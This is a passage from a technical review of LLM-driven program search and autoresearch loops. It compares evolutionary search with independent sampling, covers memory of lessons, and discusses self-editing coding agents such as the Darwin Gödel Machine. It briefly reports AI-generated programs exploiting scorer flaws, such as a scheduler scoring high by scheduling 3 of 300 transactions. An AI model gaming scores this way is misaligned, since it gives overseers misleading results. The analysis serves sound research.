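| Best score so far, averaged over the run | 0.78 | < 0.001 |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.29 | < 0.001 |
| Effective dimension | −0.14 | 0.011 |
| Reach | 0.12 | 0.039 |
| Variety of programs tried | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Tokens used | −0.01 | 0.94 |
| Hours taken | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The first correlation is partly true by construction, since a run that ends with a high score has usually had a high score for some time. The second may reflect differences between tasks more than between agents, because agents improve both earlier and by more on easy tasks. Among the sparse tasks, the second correlation is close to zero (0.02).

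The researchers conclude that good searches travel far in a few directions, but the evidence is weak. Neither reach nor effective dimension correlates significantly with results within the dense tasks or within the sparse ones, and p-values of 0.011 and 0.039 are not strong evidence among twelve tests. The lack of any link between variety and results is more informative, because archives and islands are meant to preserve variety. OpenEvolve tried the most varied programs of the six agents but stayed closest to the starting code.

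### Simple sampling as a rival

All these policies assume that building on earlier versions is worthwhile. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by comparing ShinkaEvolve with their two simple methods, independent sampling (best-of-N) and sequential conditioned sampling. With a budget of $20 per method per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six.

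Counting ties separately, independent sampling won on two problems, tied on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a second run could change the count. The results weaken the claim that a complex system is clearly better, but they don't show that sampling is better.

Neither of the two simple methods selects programs by score, so comparing them shows the effect of using earlier programs at all. Sequential sampling, which uses them, beat independent sampling on four of the nine problems, lost on two and tied on three.

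In machine-learning competitions, by contrast, where each method had 24 hours on one GPU, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two of ten competitions, while sequential sampling did so in six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have done worse because it sometimes writes patches instead of whole files, or because each program depends on the previous ones, so a bad early choice can make later programs worse.

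### Equal numbers of tokens

Researchers usually compare searches by the number of programs each one tests. This favors evolutionary search, because its prompts contain earlier programs and so use more tokens per candidate. To measure the difference, Oved, Pony and colleagues compared logs from three evolutionary systems on five tasks with 8,000 independent samples per task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026). The logs covered 40 runs of 200 rounds for each pairing of system and task.

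Each proposal from the evolutionary systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Independent sampling could therefore make about six times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling at equal token cost. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems. In the Heilbronn problem, the program must place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

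| Task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Assigning requests to model servers | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

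In the main experiment, which used GPT-5-mini, the advantage of evolution was 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. The other three cases were all on the Heilbronn problem.

Comparing methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of proposals changed the results less than the paper's title suggests. After the researchers removed invalid programs, the average ratio to sampling's score was 1.09 at equal proposals and 1.07 at equal tokens. At equal proposals, 11 of the 15 cases were already within 5% of sampling. Removing the invalid programs had a much larger effect. One transaction scheduler had scored 5.06 times as high as sampling by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, and that ratio fell to 1.02 when such programs were excluded.

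A 4% improvement can also be large on some tasks. In circle packing, good solutions differ by fractions of a percent, and Gideoni and colleagues' methods all ended within 0.2% of one another on the version with 26 circles. The comparison also stops at 8,000 samples. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving, so longer runs might favor evolution more.

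### Revising programs without an archive

The second token-matched study separates revising a program from keeping an archive. In November 2026, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, ran six searches on 40 programming-contest problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each search had 600,000 tokens per problem, and every call to the model counted. Their own method, FlashEvolve, works like this:

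1. Two branches each write a program from the problem statement and revise it, for six programs in all, using the results of public test cases.
2. Later attempts start from the best program so far and stop after two revisions in a row without an improvement.
3. If such an attempt doesn't produce a new overall best, the branch restarts with a different algorithm.
4. After every second attempt, the model writes short notes for later attempts.

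*Independent refinement* is simpler. It repeats the first step until the tokens run out and never passes a program from one attempt to the next.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1429 |
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1402 |

Both short-refinement methods beat best-of-N and ShinkaEvolve by 116 to 158 points, and all four differences were statistically significant. In a separate comparison, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points lower than both. Since independent refinement did as well as FlashEvolve, the gain seems to come from revising programs in response to test results. In a direct test with five runs per method, starting from the best program added 41 points, which could be due to chance. Removing the restart rule made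 no clear difference either.

ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because examples from its archive filled almost half of each prompt. That doesn't fully explain its score, though. With twice as many tokens, it tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve, and still finished 108 points behind. Each of its programs therefore used more tokens and, on average, improved the score less.

Building on the best version can fail when the early versions are all bad. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In all nine, the first program it kept had failed every public test, and later programs that failed only tied with it. Every attempt that built on the best program therefore started from one that had failed every public test, and stopped after two revisions.

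Xu and colleagues adapted ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve themselves, and those systems' developers might have obtained better scores with them. Xu and colleagues had also used ten of the 40 problems while designing FlashEvolve. FlashEvolve led best-of-N by 260 points on those ten and by 67 on the other 30, and the lead on the 30 alone was not statistically significant. On two other sets of problems, FlashEvolve clearly beat ShinkaEvolve but did not clearly beat best-of-N.

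### An experiment in which starting over failed

AIRA2 gives the strongest evidence for building on earlier versions. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Hambardzumyan and colleagues had its eight agents begin every attempt with no parent script and no memory of the last attempt. The system then chose the script with the best validation score, so this was best-of-N with agents that could debug their own code.

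| Hours of search | With evolution | Without evolution | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 10.8 |

The scores are average percentile ranks, with standard errors of about 3.5 points. Tripling the search time from 24 to 72 hours raised the score by 1.2 points without evolution and by 4.2 points for full AIRA2. After 72 hours, the version without evolution had a medal rate of 47%, compared with 61% for the full system. Without evolution, AIRA2 running on eight GPUs ended at about the level it reached with evolution on one GPU.

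The experiment removed both the parent scripts and everything the agents could learn from earlier attempts, so it doesn't show whether the rank-based rule is a good way to choose parents. In FML-bench, which comes closer to testing such rules, the agents that mostly built on the best version did as well as any of the original six. A loop can benefit greatly from having a tested version to build on even if the choice among good versions makes little difference.

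### Why the comparisons disagree

The remaining puzzle is why starting from scratch cost AIRA2 so much but cost so little in most of Oved and colleagues' comparisons. A simple calculation helps. After n independent samples, the next one is the best so far with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best (ignoring ties). Suppose an edit costs r times as much as a fresh sample. Editing then finds an improvement more cheaply when its chance of success p satisfies

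$$p > \frac{r}{n+1}$$

With r = 5.7, the average in Oved and colleagues' main experiment, the minimum p is:

| Samples so far | Chance that the next sample is the best | Chance an edit needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Sampling is hard to beat early on, but its chance of progress keeps falling. Editing should overtake it eventually, provided that better programs exist and the model's edits can still reach them. (The calculation ignores the size of each improvement.)

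The value of r depends on the unit used to measure the budget. Tokens are a reasonable unit when a program runs in seconds, but not when each experiment occupies a GPU for hours. If running an experiment uses ten times as much of the budget as writing a fresh program, r falls from 5.7 to 1.4, because both kinds of candidate need the same experiment. At 100 times as much, r is almost 1. Long training runs therefore favor editing, which may be why independent sampling did badly against AIDE on Kaggle but was competitive on mathematical problems.

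Two searches that use the same number of tokens can still differ in price, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. On ten of the contest problems, Xu and colleagues paid about $6.11 per problem for best-of-N and $3.56 for ShinkaEvolve with the same number of tokens, since more of ShinkaEvolve's tokens were input. Comparing searches at equal tokens is therefore somewhat unfair to those with long prompts.

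The choice of unit can't account for the whole disagreement. AIRA2's comparison matched GPUs and hours, so the evolving agents may have used more tokens. But the version without evolution scored 65.2 after 72 hours, while the full system had scored 71.8 after only 24. Token use could explain this only if the evolving agents used more than three times as many tokens per hour.

The amount of computation an experiment needs is not a complete explanation either. Contest programs run quickly, yet revising them beat best-of-N by more than 100 points. Heilbronn programs are also quick to check, and evolution had its largest advantage on them with two different models. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, both iterative methods also beat independent sampling on a Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing can repeatedly improve a good Heilbronn program, while on their other tasks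 a fresh sample is nearly as good as an edit. That fits the idea that density matters, but nobody in these studies measured p independently of the results it is supposed to explain.

The strength of the proposer matters too. The same three systems tasks that gave evolution almost no advantage with GPT-5-mini gave it 6% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The contest problems show a clearer pattern. These scores come from the researchers' own, more lenient scoring rules:

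| Model | Best-of-N | Independent refinement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1431 | 1608 | 177 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1578 | 1656 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1843 | 1868 | 25 |

The better each of the three models did without revision, the less it gained from revision. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense if a strong model's best samples leave little to fix.

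The model's strength relative to the task is probably what matters. AIRA2 used Gemini 3.0 Pro, a strong model, and still lost almost 11 points without evolution. A winning Kaggle entry usually takes many rounds of training and correction, which even a strong model can't fit into one attempt. Running AIRA2 with parents drawn at random, and again with the best version as the only parent, would show how much of those 11 points depends on choosing the right version.

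## Learning from results between rounds

In Karpathy's two-day run, 680 of the 700 experiments produced no improvement. Later rounds can benefit from those failures only if the model receives some record of them. The record can take several forms.

| What the loop keeps | How it enters the next proposal | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A table of edits and scores | The model reads it in the prompt | It doesn't show why an edit failed |
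| Full logs and transcripts | The agent opens them when it needs them | They outgrow what the model can read at once |
| Written lessons | The model reads them in the prompt | A false lesson rules out good ideas |
| A tree of hypotheses | The agent reads it before choosing a branch | One misread result can mislead a whole branch |
| Updated weights | They change the model that proposes | Nobody can find and delete a single wrong lesson |

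A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*), so an agent has to condense its history during a long run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual methods and their drawbacks. Keeping the latest steps word for word and summarizing the rest may lose early results. Moving details into files preserves them, but the agent has to reopen the files to use them.

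An agent can undo its own work even when it starts with a fresh context. *LoopsBench* (2026) compares four loop designs on long coding jobs. The Ralph loop, which restarts a coding agent for whatever work remains, used 13 context segments per run, while a design that hands tasks to many short-lived workers used 98. The design with short-lived workers had the best results, but in all four designs agents broke things that had worked before.

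### Classical optimizers on the autoresearch task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compared language models with older optimizers on Karpathy's training task. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time and ran three times. Most methods could change only 14 settings in the script, such as depth, batch size and learning rates, within ranges the researchers had chosen.

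One of the older methods, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), treats a choice of settings as a point x in space. It draws new points from a bell-shaped cloud:

$$x = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim N(0, C)$$

Here m is the center of the cloud, σ its size and C its shape. After each round of trials, CMA-ES moves the center toward the better points and stretches the cloud in the directions that worked. If deep models do well only with small batches, C comes to reflect this relationship, and later proposals tend to change depth and batch size together.

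The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value x is in the good group, ℓ(x), and in the rest, g(x), then tries values with a high ratio ℓ(x)/g(x). If learning rates near 0.02 make up 40% of the good trials and 10% of the others, their ratio is 4.

Both methods condense the history into numbers that they update by a fixed rule, whereas a language model receives the history as text and has to work out the pattern again for every proposal. The starting script scored about 0.991 (lower is better).

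| Method | What it may change | Best score, average of three runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
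| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

(LLAMBO uses a language model to predict how well untried settings would score.)

In the fixed space, the classical methods clearly beat the language models. Letting the models edit code freely narrowed the gap, but Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it didn't close it. I would call Opus 4.6 and TPE a tie, though, because their scores differ by only 0.0002, while runs of the same method vary by about 0.002. A stronger model doesn't always help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Qwen (0.9826). But these models date from early 2026, and Opus had already closed nearly all of the gap between Qwen and TPE, so a newer model could easily change the order.

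The researchers also conclude from the rate of memory crashes that small and mid-sized models track the state of a search poorly. LLAMBO is told which earlier settings crashed, yet its trials crashed almost as often as randomly chosen ones. A second version of LLAMBO crashed in 61% of trials, but this is weaker evidence because its code doesn't pass failed trials to the part that predicts scores.

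Avoiding crashes doesn't fully explain the ranking either. SMAC, another classical optimizer, ran out of memory in 36% of its trials and still reached 0.9778. The agent limited to 14 settings rarely crashed, but it stayed so close to the starting values that it barely improved on them.

### Centaur

Centaur, the researchers' own method, shares CMA-ES's state with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings in every trial. In 30% of trials, the model is shown that proposal, the state (the mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C), the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. It may then replace the proposal with its own, and it nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the result whether it or the model chose the settings.

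In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and full attention in every layer. The model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, which suit the hardware better, and chose short attention spans to save memory. It also raised one learning rate. The resulting configuration set a new best score for that run.

Centaur scored 0.9763 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9766 with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, about the same as TPE. With Opus 4.6 it scored 0.9739, the best average in the study. Giving the model more control made the results worse. When the 27B model made 80% of the proposals, Centaur scored 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone.

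The reason Centaur works is less clear. In the one run that the researchers broke down, the model chose 88 of 275 trials and found 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of 7%, compared with 10% for CMA-ES's own proposals. The model may have helped indirectly, by trying points that CMA-ES wouldn't have tried but could then learn from. Varying the model's share of the proposals also doesn't test whether the model needs the optimizer's state. Testing that would require running Centaur with a model that is given only the trial history, and again with random changes in place of the model's.

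### Lessons in words

A log can show why an attempt failed, so many loops have a model read it and write down a lesson. In GEPA, the lessons go into the prompt that the loop is improving. A lesson is lost if the loop discards that prompt and its descendants, or if a later rewrite deletes it. Hu and Tang's measurements of GEPA cover the whole system, including its pool of prompts, so they don't show how much the written lessons contribute.

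MARS, a tree-search agent built by Chen and colleagues, stores its lessons separately. After each working script, one model extracts the findings from the log, and another compares the script with the best one so far. The lesson records the change, its effect and a rule for the future. A reviewer removes duplicates, and the 30 most recent lessons go into the prompt. About 66% of later scripts cited a lesson, and 63% of the lessons they used came from another branch of the tree. Removing the whole memory sharply reduced performance on 22 Kaggle competitions, and removing only the comparison with the best script also reduced it.

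Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check all 3,611 lessons for accuracy. It judged that 88% identified the right cause of the change in score, and a manual check of 20 lessons gave a figure of 90%. At that error rate, a prompt with 30 lessons contains three or four false ones. The true number could be higher, because both checks were done by reading, without rerunning any experiments.

On a cancer-detection task, averaging two networks scored 0.976, while one of them alone scored 0.982. MARS concluded that the other network had not finished learning and had lowered the combined score, so it wrote a rule against averaging networks of unequal quality. The rule may be right, but if the weaker network only needed more training, later rounds would avoid averaging when it could have helped.

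### One score for several changes

The difficulty of deciding which change deserves the credit for a result is called the *credit assignment* problem. The earlier example of the learning rate and the warm-up shows how hard it can be. Suppose a candidate makes both changes at once and raises the score from 70 to 75. The loop knows that the pair helped but not what each change did. An ablation, which removes changes to see what happens, fills in the other two cells:

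| | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old learning rate | 70 | 69 |
| Higher learning rate | 68 | 75 |

Warm-up costs 1 point at the old learning rate and gains 7 at the higher one. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

$$(75 - 68) - (69 - 70) = 8$$

Removing the changes from the final script one at a time would give different estimates of their effects. The score drops 7 points without the warm-up and 6 without the higher learning rate, a total of 13, although the two changes together gained only 5. One fair way to divide the gain is to average each change's effect over both orders of adding them, which economists call the Shapley value. The learning rate then gets (−2 + 6)/2 = 2 points and the warm-up gets (−1 + 7)/2 = 3.

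The loop has already run two of the four versions, so the ablation needs two more runs. Those take ten minutes in autoresearch but 76 hours in Hugging Face's data search. Noisier scores require more runs. If a single score has a standard deviation of 1 point, one run of each version gives the interaction a standard error of 2, and an effect of 8 is easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the standard error is 8, and reducing it to 2 takes 16 runs of each version, or 64 in all.

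The number of combinations doubles with every added change. Testing all combinations of Karpathy's 20 improvements would take over a million runs. Removing each one separately takes only 20 runs, but it can miss the benefit of two changes that do the same job, because neither seems to matter while the other is present.

Making one change per round avoids much of this, but a lesson can still become false after later changes. An agent that tries warm-up first will correctly note that it lowers the score. Once the learning rate is higher, that note is wrong and discourages the agent from making a change that would now gain 7 points. For its lessons to be useful, the agent therefore has to record which version each one came from.

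### Persistent files

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoFyn, a system that takes some precautions against outdated lessons. Every round starts a new model session that receives only what earlier rounds wrote to disk: the goal, the results so far, rules, open hypotheses, past failures and the best artifact. Each rule is a command, stored with its reason and the round in which the agent learned it. The agent is supposed to retire a rule when the code it concerns is gone, and to keep verified facts apart from guesses. The software enforces the new sessions, but separating facts from guesses depends on the model following its instructions.

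On the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the open model GLM 5.2 scored 32.0 out of 42 points with AutoFyn and 20.7 with its developer's own coding agent. AutoFyn also differs from that agent in run length, tools and number of cooperating agents, and Hasan and colleagues say they did not isolate the cause of the higher score. The loop still stalled despite the files in a security audit of pnpm, a tool for installing software packages. AutoFyn confirmed thirteen exploits in the first eight rounds, then went a long time without another before completing a last one in round 129.

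Evidence on written notes is mixed elsewhere too. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, notes from past tasks were the most useful single addition to a scaffold. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists two 2026 studies of standing notes files for coding agents as null or conflicting results.

Jaiswal (2026), in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, tested whether lessons carry over between tasks. Agents made 40 attempts at each of six machine-learning tasks, with and without a shared memory. With the memory, results were better on four tasks, practically the same on one and worse on one. One lesson from training a small language model was to increase the model's capacity before loosening its regularization (the limits that prevent overfitting). On an image task, the agent kept that order but adjusted a different regularizer. Jaiswal calls the results preliminary.

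### Arbor's hypothesis tree

Each node in Arbor's tree holds a hypothesis, the lesson from testing it, and a record with the score and a link to the code. Nodes near the root describe broad directions, and the leaves describe single experiments. After an experiment, the coordinator writes the lesson into the leaf and revises the lessons in all the nodes above it. It rereads the tree before each choice, so it doesn't depend on a shortened conversation history.

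Arbor's lessons changed during a run on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, in which it revised the scaffold of a search agent. Its first hypothesis was that the agent chose answers that missed some detail of the question, and stricter checking did help. Further experiments suggested that a checker rarely recovers a correct answer that no search has found. Arbor then had the agent run several independent searches and compare the evidence they found. Accuracy on 300 test questions rose from 45.3% to 67.7%. The final figure is probably a little too high because Arbor also used these questions to decide which versions to accept, but it accepted only three, too few to explain a gain of 22 points.

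*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* also tests the memory itself on 22 Kaggle competitions:

| Version | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| Full Arbor | 18 |
| Lessons, but a flat list instead of a tree | 14 |
| Tree, but no lessons passed upward | 12 |

This suggests that the lessons matter at least as much as the structure that holds them. Each percentage in the paper corresponds to a whole number of competitions, which is consistent with a single run of each. If the results were independent, even the gap between 18 and 12 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

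### Logs and weights in ARTS

In ARTS, the scientist can open the code and log of any earlier experiment, and it adds a one-sentence insight to a notebook after each new experiment. Juneja and colleagues removed the notebook on two tasks but left the old logs available, so the test measures only what the notes add to the logs. The error rose from 0.499 to 0.762 on classifying brain activity, and the score fell from 0.843 to 0.690 on recognizing old Japanese characters. Skipping the initial audit, in which the scientist studies the data and the scoring before any experiment, worsened results on both tasks more than removing the notebook did.

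A second version of ARTS stores experience in the scientist's weights, which most loops never change. It uses *test-time training*, meaning that the model trains while it works on the task. The scientist is Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and each training step works like this:

1. The scientist reads the search tree and makes eight proposals, each naming a version to build on and a hypothesis to test.
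2. The executor implements and runs them.
3. A proposal earns a reward of 1 if its score is in the top 30% so far and 0 if it merely matches or beats the starting program. It gets −0.2 for a worse score and −0.5 for no valid score.
4. Training makes proposals like the better ones in the group more likely. It adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Training raised the average normalized score over twelve tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, where 1 is the best human result. In a test on three tasks, rewarding only new best scores gave an average of 0.29, compared with 1.03 for the reward above, probably because new bests are too rare to learn from.

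About nine tenths of the gain came from five of the twelve tasks. One was predicting who survived the *Titanic*, where the trained scientist's search reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 83% for the benchmark's best human result. The passengers' fates are public, so leaked answers may have raised that score. The gain in language modeling is more convincing, because the loss fell from 4.34 to 3.52, below the 3.83 that ARTS reached with o3 as the scientist.

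Training used three GPUs instead of one, although only one of the three ran experiments. The trained scientist still read the search tree, so the results don't show that weights can replace a written record. Testing the trained scientist with an empty tree would show what it had stored in its weights.

### Do agents revise their beliefs?

An agent may get better results with a memory without revising its beliefs. The memory may only stop it from repeating earlier attempts, or the longer prompt may produce different samples for other reasons. To count as revising a belief, the agent should expect something, see evidence against it and choose a different experiment because of that evidence.

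Agents work differently when they keep context from earlier tasks. In *No Reset* (2026), agents that did so took fewer steps as early as the second task, when their context was still far from full. On 420 software tasks, they opened fewer files, made their first edit sooner and spent a larger share of their steps on testing. They seem to have used what they had learned, but mostly facts about their surroundings rather than corrections to a mistaken theory.

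In ARTS's work on brain activity, two changes to a promising network made its score worse. The scientist read the logs, saw that the error was still falling when training stopped, and kept the approach, which later produced the best result on the task. AIRA's score-based search tried a similar network once and never returned to it. The scientist's diagnosis affected its choice but remained untested, because the next version added a different kind of data augmentation instead of training the failed versions for longer.

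Juneja and colleagues also counted how often each system built on a version that ran properly but scored below its parent. ARTS did so for 1.4% of such versions and AIRA for 92.7%. ARTS's low rate could come from learning from evidence, or from a simple rule against building on such versions, which would not require any beliefs.

Other evidence suggests that agents often fail to learn from their results. LLAMBO's model kept crashing even though it could see its earlier crashes, and in the transcripts that Takahara and Mizoguchi cite, agents ignored evidence more often than not. An agent can also state a belief that doesn't affect its next experiment. On a maze task that requires a network with memory, ARTS's scientist wrote at three steps that memory was missing. But it had to list several ideas with probabilities, and each time a random draw picked a less demanding one. According to the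 appendix, this search never tried a network with memory and stopped at a reward of 48.57, but according to the main text, it built one and reached 53.0.

The ablations of Arbor, MARS and ARTS can't settle the question, because removing the lessons also shortens the prompt. The swap test suggested earlier for hypotheses would avoid this problem by replacing the agent's lessons with equally long ones from an unrelated task.

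## Whether gains level off or compound

A loop that keeps the same agent throughout usually slows down because it finds the easy improvements first. If the loop edits the agent's own scaffold, each improvement might make the agent better at finding the next one, and gains could compound. There is good evidence that loops with a fixed agent slow down, but much less evidence that agents improve faster when they edit their own scaffolds.

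### A formula for a fixed agent

AIRA2 ran for up to 72 hours on 30 Kaggle competitions, with one, two, four or eight agents working in parallel. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted one formula to all these runs. For N agents and t hours, it gives an average percentile rank of

$$P(N,t) = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

The fraction g/(g + 1) keeps P between 0 and 100, and g is the ratio of the points gained to the points still missing. The logarithms cause the slowdown, because in a long run every tenfold increase in time adds roughly the same amount to g.

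For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the fit gives α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. With base-10 logarithms, eight agents and 24 hours give g = 0.973 × 1.81 × 1.60 = 2.81, so P is about 74, compared with a measured value of 71.8. The table gives the formula's value first and the measured value in parentheses.

| Model and agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0, one agent | 41.5 (41.3) | 57.4 (56.8) | 63.0 (63.5) |
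| Gemini 3.0, eight agents | 59.6 (59.9) | 73.8 (71.8) | 78.0 (76.0) |
| Gemini 3.1, eight agents | 62.4 (71.7) | 82.5 (81.5) | 86.9 (83.1) |

According to the formula, running eight Gemini 3.0 agents for 720 hours instead of 72 would add less than six points.

The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the Gemini 3.0 results, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the data are four smooth curves, and neighboring points on a curve are almost the same measurement. The formula also assumes that P approaches 100 if the agents have enough time, so the fit can't test whether P levels off below 100.

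The bottom row is a prediction for runs that were not used in the fit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β from Gemini 3.0, on the theory that it describes how the agents work together and not which model they use. They fitted α and γ to Gemini 3.1 runs with one and two agents, then predicted the result for eight. The typical error was 3.6 points, which is good for a calibration on so few agents.

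The predicted curve has the wrong shape, though. It is nine points too low at 3 hours and almost four too high at 72. The predicted gain between 24 and 72 hours is more than four points, but the measured gain was 1.6. Hambardzumyan and colleagues take the new, lower γ (0.481) as a sign that Gemini 3.1 improves quickly and then levels off. In the formula, a lower γ has the opposite effect. From 3 to 72 hours, g grows fourfold with Gemini 3.1's parameters and only 2.4-fold with Gemini 3.0's. The stronger model therefore levelled off sooner than the formula can describe.

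The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours C = N × t between agents and time. It treats γt and βN symmetrically, so g is largest when they are equal, which gives

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma C}{\beta}}$$

For 192 GPU-hours, the best split is about ten agents for 19 hours. If the budget doubles, the best split has 1.4 times as many agents, each running 1.4 times as long. Parallel agents also did better in the measurements, where eight agents led a single agent with the same total GPU-hours by 3.1 points after 24 GPU-hours and by 7.5 after 144.

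### Where long runs stall

Acceptance rates in other loops vary widely. The loop that improved the TDAD tool accepted 4 of its 15 edits, while Karpathy's two-day run found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives a more detailed record of an agent that works on each proposal for up to an hour. Its tasks include open problems in quantum information, quantum circuit routing and the design of small language models.

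Of 104 proposals, 39 beat the version they started from, 58 only matched it, two were worse and five produced no valid solution. For eight of the 39, at least part of the gain came from flaws in the scorer. Ganesan also plotted all 47 scored proposals on six of the problems. Sixteen set a new best, all in the first or second round of a session.

On two problems, progress resumed after Ganesan replaced the agent's list of search strategies. One problem was to write a certain quantum state as a sum of as few simple states as possible. In the first session, the agent found nothing better than the known sum of 12 terms. In the next session, it used the new strategies and found a sum of 10. The search space had contained that solution all along, so the first session was limited by which candidates the agent was likely to propose.

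A loop can also stall because it accepts candidates that scored well by luck, or because it doesn't choose the right candidate when there is one. *Measure Then Revise* (2026) proposes taking the best result that any candidate achieved and measuring separately how much of it the loop lost to its spending limit and how much it lost by choosing the wrong candidate. More rounds would do little for a loop that mainly loses by choosing the wrong candidate.

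Changing the model can help more than giving the agents more time. With eight agents, Gemini 3.0 took 24 hours to reach the rank that Gemini 3.1 reached in 3 hours.

### What compounding requires

Suppose one edit in ten helps at first, and each improvement makes the next one 20% less likely. Suppose also that the agent is editing itself, so each accepted edit raises its chance of finding the next improvement by some percentage. After seven improvements, the expected wait for the eighth depends heavily on that percentage:

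| How much better each edit makes the agent at improving itself | Expected wait for the eighth improvement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48 rounds |
| 10% | 24 rounds |
| 25% | 10 rounds |
| 40% | 5 rounds |

The first improvement took ten rounds. With an effect of 10% per edit, feedback halves the wait for the eighth improvement, but progress still slows. Progress speeds up only if the effect is above 25%, because at 25% it exactly offsets the growing difficulty (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

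To demonstrate any feedback, researchers have to show that the edited agent is better at making improvements. A higher task score doesn't establish this, because an agent could get better at Kaggle competitions without getting better at rewriting agents. The direct test is to give the old and edited agents the same starting program and budget, then compare the programs they produce.

### The Darwin and Huxley machines

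Both of these systems take their names partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a language-model agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a benchmark. Their coding agent edits its own code in four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring high scorers that have few offspring.
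2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the most promising agents go on to 200.
4. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is low.

Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the scaffold, such as better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviews its own solutions. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, so luck in selection may have inflated the final figure but can't explain a gain of 30 points.

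Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a control in which the original agent wrote every modification. The full system beat it on both benchmarks, which is evidence of feedback, because the main difference was whether improved agents did the editing. Another control, which kept no archive and always built on the latest version, also did worse than the full system. Neither control shows that progress accelerated, because an improving editor can beat a fixed one even as its gains shrink.

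The design assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at editing itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute this. They judge an agent by its *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

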